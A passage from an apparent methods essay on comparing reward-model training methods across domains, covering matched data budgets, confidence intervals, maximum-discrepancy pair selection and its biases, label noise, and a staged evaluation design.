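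The training sets also have to be comparable. *ContextPRM* trained PRMs on one subject at a time and tested them on all 14. Training on psychology improved average accuracy over majority voting by 3.6 points, philosophy by 3.4, physics by 1.7 and history by 1.2. The paper attributes the differences to how much logical reasoning each subject involves, but the training data had 7,901 solutions in psychology and 1,275 in history. Quantity can't be the whole explanation, since philosophy led to a larger improvement than physics with fewer than half as many solutions, but equal samples would have made the comparison much clearer.

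"The same data" can mean the same solutions, the same number of written assessments, or the same budget. Lee's generative ORM and PRM started from the same solutions, but after filtering, the ORM trained on 171,780 written assessments and the PRM on 94,156. Giving both methods the same number of solutions shows what the labels add. Giving them the same budget would be more useful to a developer, and the ORM would usually get more solutions because its labels are cheaper.

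Both methods should start from the same base model, because Malik and colleagues found that even differently trained versions of one model family produce reward models of different ability. The researcher should repeat the comparison with another base model. Lee's team used two base models, trained each reward model once, and found the same overall pattern with both.

Using identical training settings can make a comparison unfair. When Lee's team gave the discriminative models the same adapter settings as the generative ones, the discriminative models' results fell by about 2%. Giving each method the same number of tuning attempts is fairer.

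The researcher should also choose the measure in advance. Su and colleagues compared their training method with ordinary reinforcement learning on a mixture of domains, and tested both on creative writing, which was outside the training data. Their method was 5.3 points better in best-of-N and 2.8 points worse on pairs. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could have reported either method as better.

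### Reporting each domain first

For each domain, the researcher should report the difference between the methods with a confidence interval. Both methods' reward models should judge the same answers so that the researcher can compare them question by question. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this pairing halves the variance of the difference compared with using separate sets of answers. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends intervals on differences, and its software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

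An average score can hide conflicting results. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record scores, argues that having the best average means less when a benchmark combines very different tasks. It recommends reporting other evidence alongside the average, such as how often the leading model wins on individual tasks.

With 150 questions in a domain and s = 50, the result for that domain has a margin of error of about 8 points. If two methods were equally good in all 14 domains, there would still be a 51% chance of finding a "significant" difference in at least one of them at the 5% level. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute recommend statistical models that estimate all the domains together. These models pull uncertain results toward the average and avoid the overconfidence that comes from ignoring how questions are grouped.

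A reader who wants to apply the result to a new domain also needs to know how much the advantage varies between domains. If t = 4 and the method has a measured average lead of 5 points across 14 domains of 150 questions each, there is about a 12% chance that it is actually behind in the next randomly drawn domain.

### Testing where reward models disagree

Labeling responses in many domains is expensive, and much of the effort goes into pairs that every good reward model ranks correctly. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, label only the pairs on which two reward models disagree most. They first rescale each model's scores so that its lowest score in the pool is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models A and B and two responses to one prompt, they then calculate

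discrepancy = |(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

If A gives the responses 0.9 and 0.3 and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.2)| = 0.8.

The prompts came from six existing benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and a language model rewrote them to make them more varied and complex. The team drew 1,000 prompts and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models form 45 pairings, and for each pairing the team kept the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy between the two reward models. Claude Sonnet 4 then picked the better response in each of these 450 pairs, whereas labeling every possible pair would have taken 10,000 judgments. A reward model won if it agreed with Claude and its opponent didn't, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into a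 ranking.

The ranking differs sharply from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest score in Malik's results, came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. The older Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B came sixth with 44.1%, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%. Luo and colleagues suggest that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well some reward models handle unfamiliar, contentious cases.

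But these percentages are easy to misread because they cover only pairs on which two reward models disagree. When two models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so their agreement rates average 50% however good the models are. The ten published rates average 49.9%. Suppose two reward models disagree on only 2% of all pairs, and one is right on three quarters of those. That model would agree with the judge on 75% of the selected pairs and the other on 25%, but its overall accuracy would be just 1 point higher.

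Selecting extreme cases also gives the judge's preferences more influence. For a prompt about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, a Skywork model preferred the shorter of two sensible responses, while Claude preferred the more detailed one. Luo's team treats this as a length bias in the reward model, but it could equally be Claude's preference for detail. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's high score on RM-Bench is also evidence against a strong length bias. But the majority view of three human researchers matched Claude's on 94.5% of 200 selected pairs, so Claude's choices weren't idiosyncratic.

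The rescaling may introduce another bias. One extreme score squeezes a reward model's other scores close together, so the selected pairs are mostly those with the largest difference in the opposing model's scores. If the opposing model tends to be right when its scores differ widely, the model with the squeezed scores is at a disadvantage. The team varied the number of pairs, the judge and the sample of prompts, but not the rescaling. The ranking stayed nearly the same over five runs with new samples and was more stable than a ranking from randomly chosen pairs, but a bias in the selection would recur in every run.

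The selected pairs may also be useful for training. Training a reward model further on 4,500 of them raised its RewardBench 2 average from 56.8% to 59.9%, although its score on Focus fell by 5.4 points. The team didn't compare this with training on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so the gain may come simply from more data.

A researcher can keep much of the saving without the bias by labeling a random sample of the disagreements instead of the largest ones. Pairs that both models rank the same way can't affect the difference in their accuracy, so

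A's advantage = share of pairs on which they disagree × (share of those A gets right − share B gets right)

If two reward models, A and B, disagree on 10% of pairs and A is right on 60% of those, A's accuracy advantage is 0.10 × (0.60 − 0.40), or 2 percentage points. Repeating this calculation in each domain would give the estimates needed for the variance calculation. The largest disagreements can still show what kinds of mistakes each model makes.

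### Narrow tests first, then broad ones

In mathematics, answers are easy to check and solution steps can be labeled reliably, so researchers can change one factor at a time, as Lightman's team did. But even a precise result from such a comparison covers only mathematics.

Broad tests cover more domains but usually have worse labels. *ContextPRM* relabeled solutions from VersaPRM and found an error in 25% of those originally labeled correct. Some of those changes reflect stricter rules, but others probably correct mistakes. In a test set of response pairs, if a random share e of the labels is wrong, one model's measured lead over another shrinks to (1 − 2e) times its true lead. With 10% wrong labels, a 5-point lead looks like 4 points, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many pairs. Errors that favor one kind of response are worse, because they can reverse the result and adding more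 pairs won't fix it.

A staged design can use the strengths of both:

1. *Mathematics with human labels.* Train both methods several times and find out whether there is a difference and what causes it. A method that loses here may still do well elsewhere, so it should stay in the comparison.
2. *One change at a time.* Repeat the mathematics experiment with labels from a language model, then train and test both methods on expert-labeled solutions from one or two other subjects.
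3. *Many domains.* Run the full comparison with cheaper labels and some domains excluded from training. Have experts check a sample of labels in every domain.

Suppose a PRM leads an ORM by 5 points in mathematics with human labels, by 1 point in mathematics with model-made labels, and by 4 points in law with expert labels. The weaker labels would then reduce the PRM's lead by 4 points, and the change of subject would reduce it by 1. Lee's team completed the first stage and much of the third. Their experiments with artificial label noise covered part of the second stage, which still lacks expert step labels outside mathematics.

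### The least evidence for each claim

These requirements apply when reward models are used to choose among answers. To support a claim that also covers RLHF, a study would also need to train policies with the reward models in several of the domains. The number of domains in the table is based on a t of about 4 points, and a larger spread would require more domains.

| Claim | What to test | What to report |
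|---|---|---|
| This reward model is good at X | A few hundred new items sampled from X, with reliable labels, answers from the intended generator and enough headroom | The score with a confidence interval, compared with majority voting or with agreement between human judges |
| This reward model is good in general | About 14 or more domains sampled from a stated population, including some without answer keys and some absent from training, with several generators | The score in each domain, then an average whose interval reflects the spread across domains |
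| Training method A beats training method B in general | The same range of domains and generators, with both methods trained several times on equal data budgets from each of at least two base models, and with labels of known quality | The difference in each domain, then an average difference whose interval reflects the spread across domains and excludes zero |
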